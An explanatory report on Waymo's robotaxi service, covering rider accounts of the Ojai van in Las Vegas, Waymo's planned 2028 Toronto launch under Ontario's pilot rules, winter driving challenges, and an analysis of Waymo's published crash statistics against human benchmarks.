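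The Las Vegas fleet is mostly Ojais, with some Jaguars. Herger called it the first such fleet, but Carscoops reports that Ojais are also the majority in Denver and San Diego, which opened earlier in September.

The Ojai is a small electric van for up to four passengers. It has sliding doors, a low step and a flat floor, according to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026). Three large screens let passengers set the temperature and music. For disabled passengers, the van has braille markings, screen reader support and a handle built into the seat. In October, Waymo announced a silver version with new seats, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger, which was to reach Las Vegas within weeks.

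Several of these features would help at an airport. Sliding doors do not swing into a cyclist's path or hit the next car, and the low step makes it easier to board with a heavy suitcase.

Quartz (2026) calls the Ojai Waymo's first vehicle designed specifically as a robotaxi, while Carscoops says it is based on the Mix, an electric minivan from Zeekr. Both can be true, because a carmaker can put a new cabin on a platform it already uses for a family car. Unlike Zoox's vehicle, the Ojai has a steering wheel and pedals.

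The van was the first vehicle to use the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, which still combines cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo says the new system will let it serve snowier cities. Zeekr builds the vans in China, and Waymo installs the driving system at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo is working towards a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year there.

This division of work also matters legally. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce adopted a rule for cars that connect to outside networks. It bans Chinese-linked automated driving and communication software from the 2027 model year and communication hardware from the 2030 model year, but not Chinese seats, bodies or batteries. Waymo writes its own driving software, so the Ojai can probably comply if its communication equipment also comes from a permitted supplier. A stricter rule could still cut off the supply of vans.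 The Hyundai Ioniq 5 would then be a useful alternative, once Waymo finishes testing it.

### Several rides by day and by night

Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld was in Las Vegas during the week of SEMA, a large trade show for car parts and accessories. He found ordering a Waymo much like ordering an Uber. The app showed the price before he confirmed, and he could set the cabin temperature before the van arrived. The app can also unlock the doors automatically as the passenger approaches. Inside, a screen showed his name to confirm that he had the right vehicle, and a short video explained the first trip. He closed the doors, fastened his seat belt and pressed a button to start.

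Passengers must keep their belts on and may not touch the wheel or pedals. Waymo can ban people who break its rules, sometimes permanently.

He liked much of the driving. When a light turned green and the lane was clear, the van accelerated without hesitation. This matters because timid starts would annoy the drivers behind and waste part of each green light.

The van steered less smoothly on an exit ramp. Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld felt two or three steering corrections in a curve where he would have held the wheel at one angle, and compared it to someone steering with a game controller. He does not say which ramp it was. It may not have been a freeway ramp, since Las Vegas was not among the five areas where Waymo sold freeway rides.

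The Los Angeles news site LAist also described frequent steering corrections. Its Waymo kept adjusting the wheel to avoid anything even slightly in its way, which sometimes made the ride rough, though it stopped gently at most lights and always signalled. Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld mentions no obstacles on his ramp, so his car may have been correcting for a different reason. Neither account suggests that the car was about to leave its lane. The corrections seem to have made the ride less comfortable, which a passenger could reasonably forgive.

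The moment that struck the journalist most came in a parking lot at the end of one trip. The van found the entrance and drove in, which he preferred to being dropped off at the edge of the street. It then stopped directly behind a car that was starting to back out of its space. He got out promptly when the screen showed that he could, but after the door closed, the van stayed there for about two minutes, blocking the other car.

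The journalist does not know why the van waited. It may have stayed still in case the other car reversed further, while that car's driver could not move until the van left. The software may also have asked Waymo's remote staff for advice, or been slow to find a clear way out. Each of these problems would need a different fix, and a passenger standing outside the van cannot tell which one occurred.

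### Why choosing a place to stop is hard

Following a lane is a better-defined task than choosing where to stop, because the map shows where the lane goes and traffic rules determine who may use it. A stopping place must be legal, empty when the car arrives, safe to step out into and close to where the passenger wants to be. The car must also be able to leave without trapping anybody.

A map can store some of this, such as bus stops, fire lanes and driveways, but not which spaces are free at a given moment. If the best space is taken, the software has to stop further away, circle the block or briefly stand in somebody's way. Human taxi drivers often stand in the way, but they can see in the mirror when someone is irritated and roll forward a few metres.

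In Axios' *What it's like to ride in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025), a reporter who used the service in Los Angeles wrote that the car sometimes could not stop where asked, so the passenger might have to walk around the corner. This was partly because kerb space was scarce, which also contributed to the $65,000 in parking tickets Waymo received in San Francisco the previous year. Waymo's app lets passengers limit how far they have to walk. A short limit is convenient, but it leaves the software fewer legal places to stop.

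Parking lots are difficult because they have few of the signs and signals that organise traffic on a street, people walk down the middle of the aisles, and any parked car may start to reverse. The Waymo Driver predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds, but a drop-off can easily last a minute. A space behind a parked car may therefore look safe when the van stops and become a problem before the drop-off is over. The Las Vegas case should have been easier, because the other car had already begun to move.

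*Inside a robotaxi, throwing caution -- and logic-- to the wind* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a worse choice. On the way to the city's Farmers Market, the columnist's car turned left instead of right and stopped in the middle of a road beside a construction site, a few feet from an open parking lot. The passengers were stuck for several minutes while the columnist entered a new destination and a construction worker tried to wave the car on. Waymo replied that it was working out such problems before it expanded in the city.

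Waymo's driverless cars have had trouble in parking lots almost since the service began. When an Associated Press reporter and a colleague ordered their first ride without a safety driver, in Chandler, Arizona, the minivan blocked a shopper's car in a Costco parking lot (Associated Press, 2021). The shopper knocked on its windows, apparently without noticing that nobody was inside. Waymo has since changed the vehicle and much of the software, so the 2021 and 2026 incidents may have different technical causes, but the company evidently has not eliminated this kind of mistake in five years of development.

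A company can avoid much of the problem by setting fixed stops, which it can check beforehand for space, visibility and a clear way out. Zoox still does this in Las Vegas, according to Herger's *Zoox Ride in Las Vegas from Aria to Wynn on 09/05/2026* (2026). Waymo also uses fixed stops at some places, including Allegiant Stadium and the city's airport, but lets riders choose from many other pickup points.

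### What two minutes would mean at a terminal

The van inconvenienced one driver in a quiet parking lot. At a terminal, a lingering van would take up a space if it stood in a marked bay, but it would stop everyone behind it if it stood in a lane.

If an ordinary drop-off takes one minute, one kerb space can serve up to 60 cars an hour. If every car stayed two minutes longer, the same space could serve only 20, and the airport would need three times as many spaces for the same traffic. If the van stood in a lane that carried 300 cars an hour, ten cars could queue behind it in two minutes.

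People at a kerb usually solve such problems by talking or gesturing. A driver who wants to leave taps on another driver's window, or a traffic officer points to the exit. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos at a junction and finally called the police. The delay was extreme and had nothing to do with choosing a place to stop, but it shows how little another motorist can do when there is no driver to speak to.

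Passengers may not have much more influence. When Mike Johns's Waymo circled a parking lot in Scottsdale, the company's customer service could do little to stop it, according to Fortune (2025). An airport would want to know that its staff could reach someone with more control over the car.

Long waits after a drop-off are probably not typical of Waymo's airport service. At Phoenix's July 2026 level of about 1,080 trips a day, an extra two minutes per trip would occupy kerb space for another 36 hours in total each day. The airport's managers would have noticed that, and they have kept the service at the terminals. Orlando's airport could check during a trial by timing how long each car stays after its doors close. The worst cases would be more informative than the average, because one badly placed van can outweigh the benefit of many quick departures.

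A dedicated zone at MCO would leave the software few choices about where to stop, but robotaxis could still be delayed when leaving, particularly if several arrived together and the one in front was slow to move.

### The car that left without its passengers

Tanya Gazdik described nearly the opposite problem in her October 2026 column for MediaPost. A Waymo car pulled away in a parking lot before its passengers could reach it. Gazdik had taken several Waymo rides over the years and looked forward to more, so inexperience and hostility are not good explanations for her complaint.

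The Las Vegas van stayed too long for the driver behind it, and Gazdik's car left too soon for its passengers. Waymo cannot solve both problems just by changing how long its cars wait, because a longer wait gives confused passengers more time but also keeps the car in other people's way. Better directions would help passengers without making the car wait longer, as would a pickup point they can recognise from a distance.

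The column also complicates Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld's praise for the van that drove into the lot. A stop inside a lot can be ideal for a drop-off but poor for a pickup, because the passenger has to find the car. The Associated Press reporter had the same problem in 2021. The two riders couldn't tell the minivan to come to the kerb, so when they spotted it across a busy lot, they hurried over.

At an airport, signs to a fixed zone would make passengers much less likely to miss the car for this reason. MCO would still have to decide how long a car may wait, as Phoenix has done.

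### How much a few rides can show

These accounts are good evidence that certain faults exist. One clear observation is enough to establish that an Ojai can stop behind a reversing car. Details such as the dry road, the prompt exit and the closed door also help to rule out some explanations. For example, the passenger did not cause those two minutes by fumbling with luggage.

The same accounts are weak evidence of how often such things happen. Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld reports taking "several" rides but doesn't give a number. If he took six, and one ended with a blocked car, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from less than 1% to more than 60%. That calculation also assumes his trips were typical of the service, but visitors to a trade show probably travel to crowded places at busy times.

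Journalists also have good reason to write about unusual moments. His article's headline is about the parking manoeuvre, not the green lights the van handled well. Riders who post videos are probably even more selective. The number of such reports can therefore grow quickly as Waymo carries more people, even if each ride becomes less likely to go wrong.

His safe arrival is not evidence that the van is safe either, because serious crashes are so rare that even a considerably worse-than-average driver would probably complete a few trips without one. Waymo's crash analysis covers more than 270 million miles, but it ends in June 2026 and includes five areas, none of them Las Vegas. It also counts only crashes, so it would not include a van that blocks a car for two minutes.

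Waymo could publish the missing figure, since its cars record when their doors close and when they start moving. An airport could also require those records as a condition of its permit. Unlike ride reports, the records would show whether waits like the one in Las Vegas are rare or common in crowded places.

### The same manoeuvre after snow

Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld ends by noting that Waymo aims to open in Toronto in 2028. In Las Vegas, the road was dry and the parking lot lines were easy to see. He would like to try the same manoeuvre in Toronto after a snowfall, when the lines are hidden and a snowbank takes up half the room to move aside.

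## Toronto: the plan to carry passengers in 2028

On 16 October 2026, Waymo announced that Toronto would be its first Canadian market. It planned to have cars on the streets within days but not to carry passengers until 2028. That leaves at least 14 months between the announcement and the opening, compared with ten in Las Vegas. In Toronto, Waymo has to deal with heavy snow and with provincial rules that currently permit driverless cars only for testing.

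### The announcement

Waymo called 2028 a "goal" for its first Toronto riders and did not give a month. According to *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026), a Canadian Press story published by BNN Bloomberg, the first phase would start in autumn 2026 and consist of detailed street mapping and test runs with a driver at the wheel.

Reports gave different dates. McGrath's analysis for the public broadcaster TVO, *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?* (2026), said that test drives would start "next year", meaning 2027. Waymo's own timetable is the better guide, and MobileSyrup's *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (2026) reported in early November that residents had begun to see the cars. But onlookers cannot easily tell whether the driver or the software is steering, so the first self-driving tests may still not start until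 2027.

McLauchlan (2026), in *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto*, says human drivers will stay behind the wheel until at least 2028. Waymo normally lets employees ride without a driver before it invites the public, so if it keeps its drivers until 2028, it probably won't open the service to the public in the first weeks of that year.

The first cars are Jaguar I-PACE SUVs, which employees drive manually to build the maps, according to *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (Vorano, 2026). Waymo's operating partner is Element Fleet Management, a Toronto company that manages vehicle fleets for other businesses. Element announced a multi-year partnership with Waymo in June, four months before the Toronto plan became public (Element Fleet Management, 2026). Automotive Fleet reports that Element will manage, charge and maintain the vehicles, while Waymo remains responsible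 for how the Waymo Driver performs.

By then, Waymo had been lobbying for about a year. blogTO's *Waymo self-driving taxis could be coming to Toronto* (2025) described the company's registration with the city's lobbyist registrar, dated 6 November 2025. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher said the company would "advocate for legal frameworks" that would allow its service in Canada, according to Seek Your Sounds' *Waymo looks to bring self-driving taxis to Canada*.

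### What Ontario's pilot allows

Ontario has run a test programme for automated vehicles since 2016. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 306/15* (2015) allows people to operate these vehicles on public roads "only for testing purposes", and only if the province's Registrar of Motor Vehicles has approved the vehicle's owner.

The owner must be the vehicle's manufacturer or the organisation that converted it. Waymo qualifies because it turns ordinary Jaguars into self-driving cars. Element could not apply in its own name because it only looks after the cars.

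Waymo's approval shows that Ontario is willing to let it test, but is weak evidence of how well its cars can handle Toronto. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Guide* (2023) tells applicants to allow five to ten business days for a reply, and by June 2025 the province had approved 15 organisations, according to Forster. One company in the pilot, Gatik, began rolling out 50 automated box trucks there for the grocery chain Loblaw in 2025.

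The regulation uses the car industry's scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they can drive without human help, but only in certain places and conditions. Since 2019, Ontario has allowed tests of Level 4 and 5 vehicles with the driver's seat empty. A company that already has approval to test with drivers must submit a new application before it removes them, according to the Government of Ontario's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*.

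| | With a safety driver | With the driver's seat empty |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the driver | The person in the driver's seat, even while the car drives itself | The regulation names nobody |
| Liability | Ordinary traffic law applies to the driver and owner | The company must accept full liability |
| Supervision | The driver stays seated and watches the road | The company must be able to monitor the car remotely and bring it to a safe stop |
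| Local authorities | No special notice listed | The company must tell affected municipalities and give them a plan for work zones and emergencies |
| Minimum insurance for a car | C$5 million | C$5 million |

McGrath writes that the pilot requires Waymo to assume full liability for its vehicles. The ministry lists that condition only for driverless testing, so it may not apply to the cars now on the streets. Someone injured by a driverless car can claim from its owner or lessee, but may receive less if they were partly at fault.

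The regulation does not mention fares, so Waymo could perhaps justify charging a small group of passengers as a test of its service. California has a permit for carrying passengers during tests. But it is hard to argue that a taxi service anyone can use every day is on the road "only" for testing. Waymo probably needs a rule change before it can operate in Toronto as it does in Phoenix.

Companies in the pilot must report each collision to the Registrar within ten days. The ministry's guide also requires an annual report on kilometres driven, weather and unplanned disengagements, when the system gives up control or a person takes over. These records would be a good way to follow Waymo's progress in winter, but the regulation doesn't require the province to publish them, so Torontonians may learn much less from official data than Californians do.

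### The pilot's end date

The regulation expires on 13 October 2027, 11 weeks before 2028 begins. Forster reported that the pilot's future was uncertain.

Extending the pilot would be easy because the provincial cabinet can do it by regulation, without a vote in the legislature. In November 2025, the cabinet replaced the end date when the pilot's original ten years had about five weeks left. Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 268/25* (2025) made the change in a single sentence and took effect on the day it was filed. So if the province has announced nothing by the summer of 2027, Waymo need not assume that the pilot is about to end.

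An extension alone would leave the restriction to testing in place. To allow a regular paid service, the province would have to change that restriction, set up another programme for passenger services, or write permanent rules. It has created a separate pilot for heavy trucks under the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 161/25* (2025), which runs until August 2035. The length of that pilot suggests that Ontario is planning for automated vehicles over the long term, although it also gives companies approval "to test".

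The province has been slower with larger changes. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021) invited comments on amendments to the regulation from September to November 2021. The ministry was still reviewing them in July 2023 and later decided not to proceed with the amendments. If new rules for Waymo took as long, they could easily come too late for it to carry passengers in 2028.

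If the cabinet let the regulation lapse, the effect would be less clear. The ban on automated vehicles would end along with the permission to test them, and Waymo might argue that its cars were legal as long as somebody sat at the wheel. That argument would be much weaker for a car with nobody at the wheel, because the rest of Ontario's traffic law was largely written for human drivers. Waymo would be unwise to rely on this gap, since it depends on regulators' goodwill.

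The government should at least have evidence for its decision. The regulation required the minister to finish evaluating the pilot before 1 January 2026, and companies meet ministry staff twice a year to discuss their tests. By the time the pilot is due to end, Waymo will have driven in Toronto for about a year, including one full winter.

### Ottawa, the province and the city

The federal government sets safety rules for vehicles sold in or imported into Canada, while provinces regulate drivers, insurance, liability and traffic, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous vehicles Canada's existing regulatory framework*. Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so federal rules should cause few problems as long as the added equipment does not break a safety standard. To bring the Ojai van to Toronto, Waymo will have to show that the van meets the standards or get an exemption from Transport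 Canada, the federal transport department.

Ontario has most of the power over whether a robotaxi service can open. Driverless testing on provincial highways needs the ministry's approval in advance. Companies must tell the city about driverless tests on its streets, but the ministry's conditions do not give the city a veto.

Toronto does have some influence through its power to license ride-hailing, which McGrath says it could use to control robotaxis. But the province can overrule the city, as it has done on bike lanes and speed enforcement. McGrath says the provincial government broadly favours automated vehicles, partly because it wants to support jobs in Ontario's car industry. He thinks Premier Doug Ford is very sensitive to motorists, so the province's support may not last if robotaxis annoy them.

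San Francisco's politicians used their city's ownership of the airport to get around their limited powers. Toronto cannot do the same because a separate authority runs Toronto Pearson on federal land, most of it in neighbouring Mississauga. Waymo does not seem to have announced plans for Pearson, but it would probably also need the airport's agreement to pick up passengers there.

### What snow does to a self-driving car

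Snow affects nearly every step of the parking manoeuvre that Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld described in Las Vegas, from seeing the other car to finding a place to stop.

In falling snow, some of the lidar's laser pulses bounce off flakes close to the car, and the sensor records points in open air. Software can remove many of these points because a flake is gone by the next scan, while a parked car is still there. Part of a pulse may also pass a flake and reflect off the object behind it, so a sensor that records several echoes from each pulse can detect both. In heavy snow, too little light returns from distant objects for the lidar to detect them.

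Cameras lose contrast when the road, the sky and the parked cars are all white. Snow can also cover signs and traffic lights. Radio waves pass through falling snow much better than light does, so radar becomes more useful, but its picture is coarse and wet slush over the sensor can weaken the signal. Waymo therefore has to both write software that works in this weather and keep all its sensors clean through hours of salt spray.

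Lane markings hidden by snow may be less of a problem for a Waymo than for a human driver, because the car already has the lanes on its map. It can work out its position from buildings and poles that stick out of the snow. But other drivers tend to follow the tyre tracks in front of them, which can run across the painted lanes. A car that keeps to its mapped lane could then be beside traffic that has shifted half a lane to the left. The software has to recognise when following the tracks is safer than keeping to the mapped lane.

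Snow also makes every prediction less forgiving, because cars take longer to stop. A car's braking distance is roughly its speed squared divided by twice the product of the road's friction and the acceleration of gravity:

d = v² / (2μg)

At 50 km/h on dry asphalt, where the coefficient of friction (μ) is about 0.7, a car needs about 14 metres to stop once it starts braking. On packed snow, where the coefficient may be only 0.2, it needs about 49 metres. To stop within 14 metres on that snow, it would have to slow to about 27 km/h before braking. Waymo can program its cars to drive that slowly, but this may frustrate drivers behind them.

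In *Waymo enters a snowy city*, Kothari points out that electric vans such as the Ojai can adjust the power to their wheels within a split second of a slip. This helps them pull away and stay on course on a slippery road, but it does not increase grip, so they still need a longer distance to brake.

After a storm, ploughs push snow into the space where cars normally stop. A pickup point that Waymo's map shows as legal and empty may be under a metre of snow. If the car stops further out, the passenger has to climb over the snowbank and other traffic has less room to pass. This is a particular problem on Toronto's streetcar routes, because a streetcar cannot steer around a car stopped too close to the tracks.

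### How much winter experience Waymo has

Jason Millar, a robotics researcher at the University of Ottawa, told Forster that California was a sensible place for the industry to start, partly because of its mild climate. "In the Bay Area … you just don't get a bad day," he said. Most of the cities where Waymo has since opened service are also warm.

On its Toronto page, Waymo says it is building the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver "to safely operate across diverse weather conditions". The page gives no figures for distance driven, crashes or stoppages in snow. Waymo's first cars in Toronto, Jaguars, carry the older, fifth-generation system. Their first winter will help with maps and local driving habits, but it will provide weaker evidence about the sensors Waymo is designing for the cold. To test those sensors in Toronto, Waymo needs to use the Ojai or the Hyundai Ioniq 5 there, preferably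 by the winter of 2027–28.

Denver is the first regularly snowy city where Waymo carries the public. The service is just entering its first winter, and Waymo does not seem to have published any results from it. Denver will be a useful test of how the cars handle covered signs and slippery roads. It will be less useful for testing them on snow that stays for weeks, because the winter sun there often clears the streets quickly.

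Waymo can also choose not to drive in the worst weather. Ontario asks companies that want to run empty cars to state the conditions in which their vehicles are designed to work. The Government of Ontario's archived page *Ontario's Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* warned that some conditions could prevent driverless testing in bad weather. A service that stops during snowstorms could still meet the 2028 goal, but many people would want a taxi on those days, and Torontonians would still need other ways to get home.

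### The debate over congestion

McGrath's main objection to Waymo is that more cars will not solve any of Toronto's problems. An electric or driverless car takes up as much road as any other. Robotaxis would probably concentrate on the already congested streets of the centre, and their cautious driving could irritate the people behind them.

Waymo replies that its cars will complement public transport, walking and cycling. That could be true for someone who takes a robotaxi to a railway station, but a ride that replaces a streetcar trip adds a car to the road. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which supports the critics. How much traffic Waymo adds in Toronto will depend on how people would otherwise have travelled and how far its cars drive between rides.

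McGrath suggests that Toronto could limit the damage by capping the number of robotaxis in the busiest part of the city at the busiest times, or by using its licensing power to impose what would amount to a congestion charge on driverless cars. He concedes that a cap would apply when demand for rides is highest.

A charge seems better than a cap, particularly if the city bases it on the distance cars drive empty. Waymo would then have a reason to position its cars well and keep them from circling, and passengers could still order one at rush hour. The city would need Waymo's trip data to calculate the charge and would have to provide parking for waiting cars. A cap is simpler to enforce and might be a reasonable start while the city arranges both.

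The province could strike down either proposal. McGrath therefore wants the new council to begin soon after the October 2026 municipal election, before Waymo has enough customers to lobby for it, as Uber's did. The sign-up form on Waymo's Toronto page already includes a box for people who want to support bringing Waymo to their city.

### Jobs, data and safety

The city government was sceptical well before the announcement. BNN Bloomberg's *Could self-driving rideshare vehicles be coming to Toronto?* (2026) reported in April that the mayor's office was pushing back against driverless taxis. Mayor Olivia Chow's "priority is protecting jobs", according to CTV News' *Could self-driving rideshare vehicles be coming to Toronto?*

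Waymo and Element say they will invest in "hundreds of roles" in maintenance, customer service and validation driving. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also points to economic benefits. But these jobs are a weak answer to the objection that drivers will lose work. A mechanic's job is little help to an Uber driver who is neither trained for it nor interested in it, and far more people drive for ride-hailing companies in Toronto than Waymo and Element are promising to hire. Many of the validation driving jobs may also be temporary, because their purpose is to make drivers unnecessary.

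Technologists for Democracy, a group of technology workers and advocates, published an open letter against Waymo in the spring of 2026. The group raised concerns about jobs, congestion, privacy and Canada's control over its own data. On the day of the announcement, it asked the authorities to pause the rollout and consult residents, according to McLauchlan.

Waymo has a separate privacy policy for Ontario, but the province's pilot has no rule about what the cars' cameras may record in the street or where the company may store the recordings. The pilot does require companies to keep any records about their use of automated vehicles until three years after the regulation ends, which is currently October 2030. Investigators may need these records after a crash, but the records also worry people who never agreed to appear in them. General Canadian privacy law still limits what Waymo can do, but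 the missing rules are a reason to make the pilot clearer.

A pause while human drivers are mapping the streets would do Waymo little harm, but it would protect few people from the risks of driverless cars. The city and province could achieve more by consulting residents during the mapping and finishing the consultation before Waymo applies for driverless tests. Build Canada's Toronto chapter would probably oppose any delay, since it has argued that the city should adopt self-driving cars early.

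On safety, supporters rely mostly on Waymo's U.S. crash figures. Zeeshan Qadri, who heads a Canadian industry association for uncrewed vehicles, told Vorano that Waymo had reduced the accident rate in every city where it launched. His claim goes further than Waymo's analysis, which compares its cars with human drivers in five areas and does not measure changes in each city's total accidents. Even a very safe fleet may be too small to noticeably change a large city's accident rate.

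Two professors have made better arguments on the same side. Steven Waslander, a professor at the University of Toronto, told CTV News that self-driving cars can see in all directions at once and never get tired. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, admitted to Forster that automated driving was a concern but added, "I'm terrified about human driving". Walker Smith is right to compare the two, because people already die on Toronto's roads. But the existing evidence comes mainly from places with little snow, so it doesn't yet show whether automated driving is safer than human driving in a Toronto winter.

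### How well Waymo has kept its dates

Waymo has met many of its announced dates, sometimes early, but has done less well on its harder targets for 2026. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* lists planned openings in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit, and the goal of one million weekly rides. Waymo (2025) said the company intended to offer rides in London in 2026 with no human at the wheel.

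| Target | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San José airport | End of 2025 | Met on 12 November 2025 |
| Orlando, open to everyone | End of 2026 | Met on 15 April 2026 |
| San Diego, first riders | 2026 | Met on 1 September 2026 |
| Las Vegas, first riders | Summer 2026 | Met on 14 September 2026 |
| Detroit, first riders | 2026 | No opening announced |
| London, first riders | 2026 | No opening announced |
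| One million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Over half a million in November |

Forster reported on 9 October that Waymo was still preparing to launch in London. The mid-November count of 15 cities includes neither London nor Detroit, since all 15 are American cities that had opened by September. Waymo could still open in either city this year, but only a few weeks remain.

London and Detroit, where Waymo's openings have been delayed, are more relevant to Toronto than the four successes. In London, as in Toronto, Waymo is entering a new country and has said it needs permission for a commercial service. Detroit is about four hours' drive from Toronto and has similar winters. DBusiness' *Waymo to Bring its Autonomous Vehicle Service to Metro Detroit in 2026* reported that Waymo would open there after testing on the city's streets. The two delays may have different causes, and snow may have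 nothing to do with Detroit's. But Waymo has yet to show that it can open on schedule in a city with either of Toronto's main difficulties, which are winter weather and the need for permission in a new country.

Waymo's Toronto timetable is more cautious than its London one. When it announced the London service in October 2025, it gave itself less than 15 months to meet its target for opening. A Toronto opening at the start of 2028 would come more than 14 months after the announcement, and one at the end of the year more than 26. The company seems to have learned from experience, or to have known that Ontario's rules would take time.

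The target is also fairly modest. Waymo has promised its "first riders" in 2028, so it could meet the target with a few dozen cars and an invitation list that December. That seems achievable if Ontario changes its rules by the middle of the year. A service open to anyone in January 2028 is unlikely, because Waymo would have to finish its driverless tests and the province would have to finish changing its rules within about a year.

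In Orlando, Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel for at most about three months before the public could ride. At that pace, Waymo would have to begin driverless tests in Toronto by about the end of September 2028 to meet its goal. It could therefore test with safety drivers for two full winters first.

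## What Waymo's crash record shows and what a test run can add

When Waymo opened in Orlando in February 2026, its spokesperson Mark Lewis told WFTV that the company had measured "up to 120 million miles" and that the results showed its cars were ten times less likely to be in a crash causing serious injury or death. The claim roughly matches the data Waymo had published by then. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) described figures up to September 2025 from San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, but none from Florida.

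Ten times less likely means a 90% reduction, and Waymo's later figures are higher. Waymo reported 92% fewer such crashes after about 170 million miles and 94% fewer after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's latest analysis found 95% fewer over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It adds data from Atlanta but still has none from Orlando.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that robotaxi companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It divides that count by the miles its cars have driven with no human driver to get a crash rate per million miles.

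Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars drive. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. Both rates are based on the number of vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Comparing Waymo's vehicle count with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

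The table gives approximate crash counts derived from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The 95% intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
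| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The first row has the most impressive percentage but is based on the fewest crashes. Three crashes against 58 suggests a rate 19 times lower than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from about 7 times to more than 90. Lewis's "10 times" is well within that range.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

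The newest peer-reviewed study of this kind is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, who are Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The researchers sorted crashes into 11 types and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

### A check by an insurers' institute

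The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. This removed the light bumps that robotaxi companies have to report but most drivers don't.

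After exclusions, 64 Waymo crashes remained from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

Waymo's overall crash rate varied by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there.

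Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo calculates that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is more sensible in principle, but it makes the result rely heavily on a model. Even with the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about 76% below the human rate.

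*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also said the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Objections and replies

The first objection is that the data come from Waymo. The company replies that federal rules require it to report the crashes, and that anyone can download the list and repeat the calculation. That is a good answer for the number of crashes but a weaker one for the mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily and which Teoh and colleagues also had to use.

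Companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort reports from all robotaxi operators by type of crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model recognised only 7 of them from the companies' descriptions, although Jang had told it to use only the points of contact. The wording can evidently mislead a reader about which car hit which, so researchers should use the structured fields where they can.

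A second problem is that human drivers don't report every crash. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. This national estimate may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix, but even without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo's figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries use no correction.

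Insurance claims also avoid the problem because they do not depend on police reports. Waymo cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. When the comparison was limited to recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

A more serious difficulty is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is persuasive evidence that the cars have fewer hard collisions.

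If Waymo's cars drive two miles for every mile with a passenger, as they nearly do in California, their injury rate per mile with a passenger is about twice the published rate, but still about 64% below the human rate per vehicle mile. Human taxi drivers cover many empty miles too, so a comparison with taxis would favour Waymo more.

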